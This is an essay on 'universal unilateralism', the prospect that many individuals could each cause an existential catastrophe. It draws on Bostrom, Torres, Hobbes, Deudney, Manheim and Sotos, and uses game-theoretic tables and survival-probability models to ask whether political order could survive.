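# Universal unilateralism: could order survive if any single actor could destroy humanity?

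## What universal unilateralism means and where the worry came from

Universal unilateralism is a condition in which very many actors can each cause an existential catastrophe alone, meaning the extinction of humanity or a permanent and severe loss of its prospects. An actor may be a government, a small group or a single person. The condition is "unilateral" because none of them needs anyone else's consent or help, and it would be fully "universal" only if everyone alive had the means. No such world exists today. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and knew of no non-state actor believed to have held one. But since about 2000, several writers have worried that technology could give comparable power to far more actors, and have asked whether political order could survive if it did.

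Universal unilateralism is a condition in which any single actor could destroy humanity, and it would hold even if every person on Earth were a committed multilateralist. It differs from unilateralism in international relations, which is a policy of acting without allies or without the approval of international bodies, and which a government can choose to abandon. *Beyond the Charter Frame*, an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, treats the Bush Doctrine as unilateralism in this policy sense and concludes that, so far as the doctrine implies unilateral action, it cannot fit within the norms of the UN Charter. More recently, Colonel Jan Egil Rekstad has argued in *US China and Russia Integrated Deterrence and Escalation Management* that a more unilateralist turn in the US National Security Strategy of 2025 favours America's rivals.

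Universal unilateralism also differs from the unilateralist's curse, which is the tendency of well-meaning actors to take a harmful step too often when any one of them can take it alone. For example, a scientist might publish a dangerous secret, believing that openness does more good than harm. Universal unilateralism covers that scientist, but also people who intend harm and people who cause it by accident.

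### Existential risk and dual-use technology

Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, although the philosopher Émile Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, dates the concept to the end of the Second World War, when self-annihilation first became possible. *Agential Risks*, a longer paper Torres published the same year, divides existential risks into extinction risks, which would end the species, and stagnation risks, which would leave survivors in permanent, severe deprivation, perhaps living like present-day North Koreans or our Palaeolithic ancestors. The distinction matters because someone who would never want to kill everybody might still want to destroy industrial civilisation for good.

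Both halves of the definition concern only consequences. An asteroid, a warming climate and an engineered pathogen all count if the damage is bad enough, regardless of how likely they are or whether anyone is to blame. Universal unilateralism concerns risks like the pathogen, where the danger comes from what people do with a technology.

Authors in this field differ on how much destruction they mean. Bostrom's main argument concerns "civilizational devastation", which he defines as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. That would be by far the worst event in recorded history, but most of humanity would survive it. So an argument that individuals may one day cause devastation in Bostrom's sense does not establish that they could cause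 extinction.

The technologies behind this worry are mostly dual-use, meaning that they have both beneficial and harmful uses. (The term once referred more narrowly to things with both civilian and military uses.) Torres gives the example of centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and of the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which might help scientists cure diseases or terrorists make a pathogen. Abolishing such a technology to prevent the harm would also remove the benefits. Access tends to spread because people want those benefits, and firms and laboratories have strong incentives to make the technology cheaper and simpler. According to Torres, many of these technologies are becoming more powerful and some are also becoming more accessible to groups and individuals, so more people are able to do serious harm.

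### Agents and tools

Most early work on existential risk dealt with weapons. Torres complained that scholars had described nuclear arsenals, pathogens and nanotechnology at length while dismissing the people who might use them in a word or two, such as "psychopaths" or "terrorists". In Torres's terms, an agent is anything able to choose its own actions, and tools are the technologies it might employ in pursuit of its goals. A man-made catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, requires both.

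Torres argues that any estimate of the risk has to cover agents as well as tools, and compares two worlds to show why. In world A, there are many kinds of weapon powerful enough to destroy the world, and virtually every citizen has access to them. In world B, there is one such weapon, and only a quarter of the population has access to it. World B seems safer if we consider only the technology. But Torres concludes that world B is riskier if psychopaths live there and peaceniks live in world A.

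The comparison is a good argument against judging danger by counting weapons, but a weaker reason to feel safe in world A, which is a world of universal unilateralism. In another version, *Agential Risks* describes the inhabitants of the well-armed world as compassionate beings who "almost never" resort to violence. When each of them can end the world alone, even rare violence could be fatal to everyone. Survival then depends on how the single most dangerous person behaves, rather than on how peaceful people are on average, which is what would matter for the crime rate. World A stays safe only if everyone is peaceful without exception and nobody ever makes a catastrophic mistake. Torres accepts the second condition, noting that moral character seems to have no connection to the ability to avoid mistakes.

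### A doomsday button in every citizen's reach

Torres distinguishes terror, in which the agent intends to cause the catastrophe, from error, in which the agent causes it unintentionally. The harm is the same in both cases.

To isolate terror, Torres imagines a future in which every citizen of Earth can reach a "doomsday button", and asks who would press one on purpose. Someone who wanted extinction would have to be suicidal, or at least indifferent to his own survival, and also omnicidal, which means wanting every other human being to die. This generally rules out states, which want to go on existing. It also rules out political terrorists, who want to change the world and need it to be there afterwards. Even a suicide bomber usually dies for a group that he expects to outlive him. The few remaining types include some apocalyptic believers and some individuals with private grievances. However,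 a person could try to cause stagnation, by crippling civilisation for good, without wishing anybody dead.

Rarity of motive is a real comfort in a world where only a few hold the means, because the few are unlikely to include one of the rare people. The comfort goes once everyone has a button. If one person in a hundred million had the motive, a world of eight billion would contain eighty of them. (The rate is invented; nobody knows the true one.)

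The button in this thought experiment is an odd weapon because it costs nothing, takes no skill or time, requires no accomplices who might talk, and works on the first attempt. Real attempts at mass murder have had none of these advantages. In an article on terrorism as a threat to humanity's survival, Zachary Kallenborn and a co-author found that several violent groups had shown an interest in existential harm, but that their ambition had vastly exceeded their capability. The thought experiment assumes this gap away. That makes it a good way to find out who would want to destroy the world, but it gives no evidence on whether anything like the button can exist.

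Someone with the power to destroy humanity could also do so by accident. In an example from Torres, 500 of Earth's 10 billion people have a doomsday button, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. If the accidents are independent, the chance that none happens in a decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. Civilisation therefore has a better than 99 per cent chance of collapse within ten years, even though nobody wishes it harm. The 1 per cent is an assumption chosen for the example, and the result depends heavily on it, but this is why Torres thinks error could be a bigger threat than terror once many people have access to such power.

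There is some evidence that even careful people make mistakes. In *Agential Risks*, Torres notes that staff at a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with the deadly H5N1 bird flu strain, and that the 2009 swine flu pandemic may trace back to a laboratory mistake in the 1970s. If regulated professionals make such mistakes, Torres argues, hobbyists with home laboratories and almost no oversight would make more. That seems reasonable. But no laboratory accident has come anywhere near ending civilisation, so the record shows that containment sometimes fails, but not how often an accident would kill everyone.

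Some cases fall between terror and error. A doomsday cult might accidentally release its pathogen before its planned attack. Or a state might fire what it believes is a limited number of nuclear missiles and unintentionally set off a nuclear winter. Torres argues that, in the second case, nobody can be sure in advance how much destruction is too much, so an attacker with limited aims may cause unlimited destruction.

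### From a few hands to many

Since humans first acquired the means to wreck civilisation, a few state leaders have controlled them. There were some 70,000 nuclear warheads at the height of the Cold War, and a handful of people on each side could decide to use them. *Who shapes global risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that its writer's neighbours have no influence on whether Pakistan and India go to nuclear war. This concentration is due partly to treaties but more to physics, because an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very difficult and expensive to produce.

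Two properties of newer technologies could weaken that protection. One is self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an organism or machine that copies itself can do harm far out of proportion to the amount first released. The other is ease of copying. When the main obstacle to making a weapon is knowledge rather than material, anyone who has the knowledge can share it with almost no effort and still keep it.

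Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought these points to a wide public in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay published in *Wired* in 2000. The Register (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication arising from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he considered more dangerous than 20th-century weapons of mass destruction because they did not depend on massive resources. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", a phrase quoted in Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*. Joy wanted scientists to take up the problem as they had taken up arms control at the Pugwash Conferences, though he thought even those, which began in 1957, had started some 15 years too late.

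The British astronomer Martin Rees named both error and terror in the subtitle of his book *Our Final Hour* (2003). Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum brought the issue into political theory with *The Future of Violence* (2015). According to Torres's summary, they argue that the new technologies could undermine the social contract on which modern states rest.

In 2016, Torres contributed the study of the agent. In *Facing disaster* (2018), Torres ranked the spread of unprecedented destructive capabilities across society among three "Great Challenges" of the century, alongside environmental degradation and superhuman algorithms with the wrong values. In *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (2019), Torres added that the same spread weakens the state's capacity to enforce the law, which is the capacity one would want to rely on.

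In 2019, Bostrom contributed a general framework and the best-known thought experiment in this literature. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would see that he must keep this secret, but he would be unable to. Few of his colleagues would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the discovery. A government might close the physics departments, but the dismissed students would wonder why, and some would guess right. It might confiscate glass, but pieces would remain scattered around for years. No one in 1933 knew that a nuclear bomb would be hard to make, and Bostrom claims it was luck that it turned out to be.

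Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a ball cannot be put back once drawn. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

The closest idea to universal unilateralism in this framework is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that, with roughly today's policing and global governance, the few people who would use it even if they suffered greatly for it make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom lets ease and destructiveness trade off against each other, so a weapon that is fairly hard to make can still qualify if a single use does enough damage. Universal unilateralism is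 the extreme case, in which the means are easy to get and one use is enough to destroy humanity. A world could therefore be vulnerable by Bostrom's standard long before everyone had that power.

Milder versions of the worry have since become common in writing on security. *Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk* argues that security frameworks built around states cannot cope once non-state actors gain access to artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum computing. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) warns that rapid technological change can make weapons of mass destruction easier to acquire, deliver and use, while hostile relations between states are already eroding the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical arms. Even if these weapons became easier to obtain, they might come within reach of only a few more states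 or a well-funded group, and remain out of reach for nearly everyone else.

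## The argument from theory: Hobbes, the state and a world where anyone can kill everyone

Several of the writers who fear for political order if nearly everyone could get such weapons base their arguments on the work of the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In the 17th century, Hobbes asked what life would be like without a government and why anyone would agree to obey one.

### Hobbes on equality and fear

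A state of nature is a condition in which people live without a common power able to protect them from one another. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that it would be a state of war. His reasoning, in chapter 13, starts from a rough equality. People differ in strength and wit, but never by enough to make anyone safe. As Hobbes put it, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by banding together with others in the same danger. (Even the strongest man has to sleep.)

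Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something they can't both have, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Hobbes thought each mainly wants to stay alive, so the quarrel requires no malice on either side.

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; diffidence, by which he meant distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation, sometimes over a word or a smile. Diffidence matters most for universal unilateralism. Suppose two farmers each want only to keep their own field, but each knows that the other could kill him in the night and has the same worry about him. Striking first is the surest protection, and since both can work that out, both have a reason to hurry. They may end up fighting even though both would have preferred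 peace.

Hobbes used "war" to mean any period in which people are known to be ready to fight and nobody has an assurance that they won't, even if they rarely do. He argued that farming, trade and learning stop in such a period because no one can count on keeping what he makes. On this account, fear is enough to ruin a society even when few people die.

Hobbes's solution is for people to exchange obedience for protection. They give up the right to use force as they see fit, and a sovereign strong enough to punish any of them becomes responsible for their safety. Each farmer then has less reason to attack and less reason to fear attack. Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

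Hobbes's argument also depends on an inequality between the state and any one subject. The weakest person can kill the strongest, but he can't overpower the state, because it has the strength of everyone who obeys it. Universal unilateralism would remove that inequality. A single subject, acting alone, could destroy the sovereign, the army and everyone else.

### A state that cannot protect

Torres applied Hobbes to new technology in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019). "Omniviolence" is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for what can happen once criminals are able to attack anyone, anywhere, on a large scale. Torres describes the trend as a fall in the ratio of killers to killed as weapons improve. In a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three people launch ten million small armed drones that find their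 own targets. If one drone in ten succeeds, they kill a million people.

Torres describes Hobbes's state as a referee that settles disputes, punishes thieves and murderers, and enforces contracts. Torres argues that states will become unable to do this job if anyone anywhere can attack anyone anywhere else. On this view, states have already begun to lose that ability, and the trend is towards Hobbes's war of all against all.

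The inference is too quick, because a wider power to attack defeats the state only if something else changes as well. Almost anyone can already kill a neighbour with a kitchen knife, and states cope because they catch enough murderers to deter most people who might otherwise kill. One possible change is that the state can no longer reach the attacker. A man in California tricked women and girls into installing malware, recorded them and blackmailed them. The FBI caught him, and he went to prison for six years. Wittes and Blum imagine the same crime committed from Nigeria, and point out that many countries lack the will or the means to investigate such offences or to extradite suspects. The other possible change is that the harm becomes too large for punishment to matter, because an attack that killed everyone would leave nobody to punish the attacker.

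Torres hedges the conclusion in the Nautilus essay. New technologies may empower people less than Torres expects, or defence may stay ahead of attack, or climate change may wreck civilisation first.

Wittes (2013) had made the same use of Hobbes some years earlier in *Hoover Task Force Short Essay #2*, asking readers to imagine a world in which Hobbes's basic premise, that a powerful government can protect its citizens, was no longer clearly true. He said the technologies responsible share several features: civilians develop them in the open, the key ideas and components are widely available, newcomers can start cheaply, and victims struggle to trace an attack quickly and with confidence. Wittes saw all of these in computing and the life sciences, and thought robotics was catching up fast. He called the result a world of "many-to-many threats and many-to-many defenses". The defences are in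 private hands too, so a government might need its citizens' help to protect the public.

In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum ask whether these technologies leave "the Leviathan toothless", and they are more hopeful than Torres. In American University's *Book Review* of the work, Kathryn Urban reports that they remain confident in the nation state because they think only states have both the ability to disrupt and deter attacks and the incentive to seek cooperation across borders. They compare the internet to Roman roads, which helped bandits as well as citizens and soldiers, so Rome had to send out patrols. They likewise want governments to have more power to watch and regulate the new technologies. They argue that this need not reduce people's liberty, and give the example of airport screening, which is intrusive but leaves people freer to travel safely.

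Torres thinks that states are losing the capacity to enforce any such laws, and sees no plausible escape except a "supersingleton", a world order run by a friendly superintelligence.

Part of this disagreement comes from the range of weapons considered. *The Future of Violence* gives examples that run from online extortion to an assassin drone and a student who makes smallpox in a university laboratory. A state can control extortion well enough by catching a good share of the offenders, but it has to stop every attempt to use a weapon that kills everyone. The state that Wittes and Blum have in mind could succeed at ordinary policing and still miss one of those attempts.

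### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom reaches a similar worry without assuming that people fear one another. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". If inventions are balls drawn from an urn, the hypothesis is that the urn contains a black ball, which a world organised like ours would almost certainly not survive drawing.

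The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
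- **Diverse motives.** Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom's argument that the residual is never empty resembles the law of large numbers. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, an extortion plot or simple curiosity. If enough people have the means, some of them will want to use them. A first attack would make imitation more likely by putting the idea in everyone's mind.

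Bostrom illustrates the trade-off between ease and destructiveness with two imaginary technologies. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people can build one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons in a year. Most cities would probably avoid destruction. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team and time are needed, but a single release of the weapon can kill billions. Bostrom thinks that civilisation would then probably fall within a few years. Yet hardly anyone in that world could cause such destruction alone, and most people couldn't do it at all.

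Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, in which Szilard fails to keep secret a simple recipe for the bomb, also describes what happens to government. In the optimistic scenario, nihilists, extortionists and people who want to see what would happen destroy many cities, and the inhabitants of others flee. The authorities ban glass, execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials, pay informers and raid homes. In the pessimistic scenario, law and order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. The survivors would still know the recipe, so the danger would return as soon as they could again make glass and generate electricity.

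The optimistic scenario is hard to reconcile with the claim that universal unilateralism must bring back the state of nature. In it, government keeps the power to enforce order by becoming far more brutal, and its subjects lose their liberty and most of modern life. Hobbes might have accepted that trade, but few of the writers who now draw on him would.

A world can stop being vulnerable if people find an affordable defence or lose the ability to make the weapon. Failing that, Bostrom sees four possible ways to stabilise it: restrict technology, narrow the range of human motives, make preventive policing extremely effective (which he thinks could require worldwide surveillance), or establish global governance.

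In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković criticises the image of the urn because drawing balls blind makes invention look like a random process. He would rather map the possible technologies in advance, so that people could identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to car repair, which looks hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars but is routine for a mechanic with a good enough map of the parts. The proposal runs into Szilard's difficulty, because a map good enough for governments to identify an easy weapon would also show everyone else where to look for it.

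### The argument in five premises

Put together, these writers' concerns amount to an argument with five premises:

1. **Access spreads.** The means to cause an existential catastrophe come within reach of very many actors.
2. **A few would use it.** At least one of the actors who has the means also has the will.
3. **Deterrence does not bind them.** No threat of punishment or retaliation would change their minds.
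4. **Defence does not catch up.** Nobody can reliably block the attack or limit its effects.
5. **States cannot police everyone.** Some attempts escape notice until it is too late.

The conclusion is that order fails, either because someone uses the weapon or because everyone fears that someone will.

To destroy humanity, a person must have both the capability and the will. A million trained biologists could acquire the capability without any of them wanting to use it, while those who want to use it still lack the skill. Kallenborn and his co-author found a gap between violent groups' ambition and their capability, which is reassuring so far. But their finding can't show that the gap will last, because the premise about access concerns technology that does not yet exist.

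A critical review of Wittes and Blum's book, also titled *The Future of Violence*, objects that a greater capacity for evil doesn't automatically lead to more evil. The reviewer argues that most people are nice and will do nice things with technology. This is a fair reply to general alarm about drones, but it doesn't answer a claim about the worst few people among billions.

Ćirković raises a better doubt about the same premise. He points out that the apocalyptic residual can change, and that the useful question is which experiences put someone in it. His answer is totalitarianism. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, governments can shrink the residual by being less oppressive, and a police state built to contain it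 could make it grow. But his leading example is a fictional character, so the effect is a plausible hypothesis, with little evidence yet of how large it is.

The argument departs from Hobbes in its premise about deterrence. Hobbes put the fear of death first among the passions that incline people towards peace, and his sovereign governs by threatening people who want to live. The sovereign has no effective threat against someone who welcomes their own death and everyone else's. The premise is therefore plausible for the apocalyptic residual, but much less so for an extortionist, who wants to survive and spend the money.

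All five premises must hold for the weapon's use to cause catastrophe. Fear could make order collapse under weaker conditions, because people would only have to believe, even falsely, that others have the weapon and might use it. But in Hobbes's account, fear produces violence because striking first brings safety, and only some weapons would offer that advantage.

### When fear gives a reason to strike

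A simple game with two players, A and B, shows the difference. Each player decides whether to hold back or use a weapon. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The values are illustrative.

The first case is a doomsday weapon, which kills everyone, including the person who uses it. Each player values peace at 2 and death at 0.

| | B holds back | B uses it |
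|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses it** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A thinks that B will use the weapon with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 2(1 − *p*) to A, and using the weapon is worth 0. Holding back is therefore better unless A is certain that B will use the weapon, in which case both choices are worth 0. Hobbes's spiral of distrust doesn't start, because striking first doesn't make A safer, however much A fears B.

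The danger in this game comes from a player with different values. If B belongs to the apocalyptic residual and values everyone's death at 1 and everyone's survival at 0, B will use the weapon whatever A does. A can't deter B, because the worst thing A could threaten is what B wants.

A selective weapon kills a chosen victim and leaves no trace of who used it. If neither player strikes, both enjoy peace, which is worth 3 to each. If one strikes and the other holds back, the striker survives but loses the benefits of peace, so he gets 2 and the victim gets 0. If both strike, each has some chance of surviving, which is worth 1.

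| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A strikes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players still prefer peace to every other outcome. But if A thinks that B will strike with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3(1 − *p*) and striking is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Striking is therefore better if *p* is above one half. B can make the same calculation about A, so each player's fear justifies the other's, which is what Hobbes called diffidence. Competition adds another reason to strike. If A could also rob the victim, so that a successful first strike was worth 4, striking would be better for A however peaceful B seemed.

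In this game, Hobbes's sovereign is represented by a penalty for striking. Suppose the state catches everyone who strikes and imposes a punishment worth 2. A first strike is then worth 0 instead of 2, a mutual strike is worth −1, and holding back is better whatever the other player does. Now suppose the state identifies only one attacker in ten, so the expected punishment falls to 0.2. Striking becomes the better choice again once *p* exceeds 0.6, which is not much safer than having no state. The difficulty of tracing attacks, which Wittes stressed, therefore does more to revive Hobbes's argument than the destructiveness of the weapon does.

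A two-player game leaves out other potential attackers. When thousands of strangers could attack, killing one of them adds very little safety, which weakens the motive for a first strike. Mutual fear is more likely between rivals who can identify each other, such as gangs, ethnic militias or governments.

Bostrom describes a case involving governments that resembles the second table. In "safe first strike", he imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whichever side struck first would survive relatively unscathed. Mutual fear could then have driven two governments into all-out war even though both wanted to survive. The attacker would only need to believe that he would survive, so someone who underestimates a doomsday weapon will treat it as a selective one. Bostrom notes that war planners at the time largely ignored the possibility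 of a nuclear winter.

### Blackmail and preventive attack

Order could also break down before anyone used a weapon, because people who have one can threaten others with it, and people who fear it can attack those they suspect.

Blackmail works best with a selective weapon, because the blackmailer can prove he has it by striking once and then promise to spare those who pay. The Californian extortionist did something similar on a small scale, using recordings as his weapon. A doomsday weapon is poorly suited to blackmail. Its owner can't demonstrate it without ending the world, and someone who wants a ransom plainly wants to go on living, so the threat is hard to believe unless he can convince people he is mad.

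A government might still feel unable to take the risk. If a threat to kill eight billion people has one chance in a thousand of being real, the expected number of deaths is eight million, and almost any ransom looks small by comparison. But paying would invite more threats, most of them hoaxes. Under universal unilateralism, blackmailers would also make conflicting demands. One might insist that a government close its borders and another that it open them, so no government could keep the peace by giving in.

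Preventive attack is the more serious danger, because it brings fear back even where the weapon kills its user. The first table shows that A gains nothing by using a doomsday weapon against B, but it does not cover shooting B with an ordinary gun, which would protect A well. With eight billion lives at stake, a state that counted only expected deaths would reach the terrible conclusion that it should kill any suspect whose chance of ending the world exceeded one in eight billion, and hardly anyone could be sure of falling below that threshold.

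A policy like this would also defeat itself. Suspects would hide, and some would arrange for the weapon to go off if they died, so the state's attack would cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Anyone who expected a raid would have a new reason to acquire the weapon. A government might attack a neighbouring state for failing to control its citizens, and the neighbour, expecting this, might attack first. States would then fear each other again, even though no ordinary person had any reason to use the weapon.

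The response would depend on whether people believed in the danger. In Bostrom's story, the political will to confiscate glass appears only after nuclear explosions in a few cities. A true doomsday weapon would provide no such warning, because its first successful use would kill everyone. Governments would have to act on theory and rumour, and could easily do far too little or far too much.

### Whether people would behave like states

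Later in the same chapter, Hobbes supplies an objection to the analogy. He observes that kings have no common power over them and live in constant suspicion, with forts, guns and spies along their frontiers. But he says this doesn't cause the misery of the state of nature, because the kings protect their subjects' industry. If sovereigns can live in anarchy without ruin, perhaps people who each held a sovereign's power could too.

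States differ from individuals in ways that weaken the comparison. A state is much harder to kill than a man, so the equality on which Hobbes bases his argument about individuals hardly applied to the kingdoms of his day. States are also few and easy to find, and they have territory, populations and a future to lose. Billions of armed individuals would have a state's power to destroy without most of these reasons for caution. The peace Hobbes describes is also peace inside each kingdom, and it depends on the ruler being stronger than his subjects, an advantage that universal unilateralism would remove.

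*The Time of Perils* (2025) makes a more optimistic argument about states. It claims that several prominent theories of international relations point towards a world system of governance, meaning global institutions, norms and structures able to settle disputes, promote trust and reduce competition between great powers. These theories include realism, which emphasises power and security, liberalism, which emphasises cooperation and institutions, and constructivism, which emphasises shared ideas. If the prediction is right, humanity will probably outgrow anarchy among states, and the risk of extinction will fall as it does. However, the prediction assumes that no extinction event comes first, which is the point in doubt here. Even after settling their disputes, great powers would still have to find any lone actor who might destroy humanity.

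### Restraint without a world sovereign

Deudney, in *Bounding Power*, rejects the choice between anarchy and a ruler nobody can check. He defends an older tradition, republican security theory, which he traces from classical antiquity to the founding of the United States. Its main claim is that people are secure only if they avoid both extremes, because neighbours can kill them under anarchy and rulers can kill them under hierarchy. Technology determines how large an area this applies to, because people need protection from more distant attackers as weapons gain range and power.

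With nuclear weapons, the area is the whole planet. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) warns that a large nuclear war might make humanity extinct. He proposes a system in which states bind one another and none rules. For example, an international agency might hold part of the launch codes for every country's missiles, so that no government could fire alone. Deudney calls this system a "mutually restraining world government", since he rejects a world sovereign of Hobbes's kind but still wants government.

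This weakens the claim that only an all-powerful Leviathan could keep order once weapons can destroy the world. But it is hard to apply to universal unilateralism. Governments can share the keys to a missile because the missile is large, expensive and already in someone's custody. If anyone could make the weapon at home, there would be no key to share. States could still bind one another to police their own citizens and submit to inspection. Dividing enforcement among them would make tyranny less likely, but they would need to police at least as thoroughly as a single world ruler would. Illiberal powers might also refuse to join, suspecting that a system designed on the American model would leave America in charge.

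### Collapse without an attacker

The five premises all assume that civilisation falls because somebody attacks it or because people fear an attack. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that useful inventions could also bring it down by making it fragile. He adds this to Bostrom's types of vulnerability as a case in which the urn may contain no black ball at all. Each white or grey ball makes society depend on more systems, until one failure can bring down the rest. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

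Manheim starts by modelling a system that needs all of its *N* components to work. If each component fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). With a hundred components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the system has about a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from a neighbour when one of these failed. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips, remote servers and an internet connection, and any of these can fail for every farm at once.

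Manheim says explicitly that his argument fails unless three conditions hold. Technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport. The economy must not become so rich that backups cost almost nothing. Weaknesses must stay hard to spot in advance. Computer networks are a partial counterexample because engineers designed them to survive the failure of their parts, but Manheim replies that such designs protect only against the faults engineers expect.

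Fragility could end civilisation without any armed individuals, so preventing universal unilateralism would not be enough to make the world safe. This is consistent with the five premises, which describe one route to disaster among possible others. Fragility also reduces the power an attacker needs. Destroying a robust civilisation would take something like the doomsday button, but one person might bring down a very fragile one by disabling a few systems on which everything else relied, perhaps by accident. Such a collapse could leave many survivors able to rebuild, so it would be an existential catastrophe only if the loss proved permanent. Manheim thinks that dependence is clearly growing but that the risk is probably not yet critical.

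## Mathematical models: how survival depends on the number of capable actors

Several researchers have tried to estimate how long humanity would last if very many people could destroy it. They base their estimates on how many people have the means to do so and how likely each of them is to use those means in a given year.

In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2022) put the idea behind these models informally: "The six-sigma guy can ruin it for everyone." He meant someone six standard deviations from the average. If a trait follows a bell curve, about one person in a billion is that far out on one side, or about eight people alive today. Nobody knows whether murderous motives follow a bell curve. The simplest models leave out the people who work to stop such disasters. A reader replied under Schneier's post that a great many people do this, mostly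 unnoticed, as they did with the Y2K computer bug.

### A formula for survival

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2019) supposes that *E* actors each have a biological weapon able to end civilisation, and that each actor has a probability *P* of triggering it in any one year. The chance that a given actor does not trigger a weapon that year is 1 − *P*. If the actors behave independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *P*)ᴱ, and the chance that civilisation survives *y* years is (1 − *P*)ᴱʸ.

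The median survival time is the value of *y* at which this chance falls to one half. Taking logarithms gives *y* = ln 2 ÷ (−*E* ln(1 − *P*)). When *P* is very small, −ln(1 − *P*) is almost exactly *P*, and ln 2 is about 0.7, so the median is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*).

Sotos estimated *E* from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, where he counted 179,765 authors with five or more papers on genetic techniques. No database exists for *P*, so he assumed values. The median survival time is about 39 years if *P* is one in ten million, and about 386 years if it is one in a hundred million. Sotos concludes that the expected lifespan of human civilisation is decades to centuries, even on assumptions about human behaviour that he considers optimistic.

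The table gives the median for other numbers of actors.

| Capable actors | *P* = 1 in 10 million | *P* = 1 in 100 million | *P* = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,900 years | 69,000 years | 690,000 years |
| 179,765 | 39 years | 386 years | 3,860 years |
| 10 million | 8 months | 7 years | 69 years |
| 8 billion | 8 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

The bottom row shows full universal unilateralism. Even if only one person in a hundred million would use the weapon in a given year, civilisation would probably not last a week.

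In this formula, giving ten times as many people access to the weapon (*E*) shortens the median exactly as much as making everyone ten times as likely to use it (*P*). If *P* stays constant, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time, however small *P* is. With Sotos's *E* and a *P* of one in ten million, civilisation has a 17 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting five centuries.

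### Testing the assumptions

In the formula, everyone who triggers the weapon succeeds. Real weapons fail, and the first biological weapon that someone builds alone would probably fail more often than most. If only one attempt in a hundred worked, the effective *P* would be a hundred times smaller and 39 years would become 3,900. A value of *P* based on how many people want to kill everyone is therefore far too high unless the modeller multiplies it by their chance of success.

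The model also holds *E* constant, as it does *P*, although the worry about universal unilateralism is that *E* will grow. If the number of capable people doubles every ten years, the median falls from 39 years to 19 in the more dangerous case and from 386 years to 48 in the less dangerous one. The two values of *P* differ by a factor of ten, but the medians now differ by a factor of only about two and a half, because growth in *E* soon offsets a low *P*.

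The end of civilisation is certain in Sotos's model because he assumes that people never get better at preventing it. If better defences or policing instead halved the yearly risk every ten years, starting from the more dangerous case, the risks in all future years would add up to a finite total, and civilisation would have a 77 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Nobody has shown that people will get better at prevention, but forecasts over several centuries depend more on whether they do than on the exact number of geneticists.

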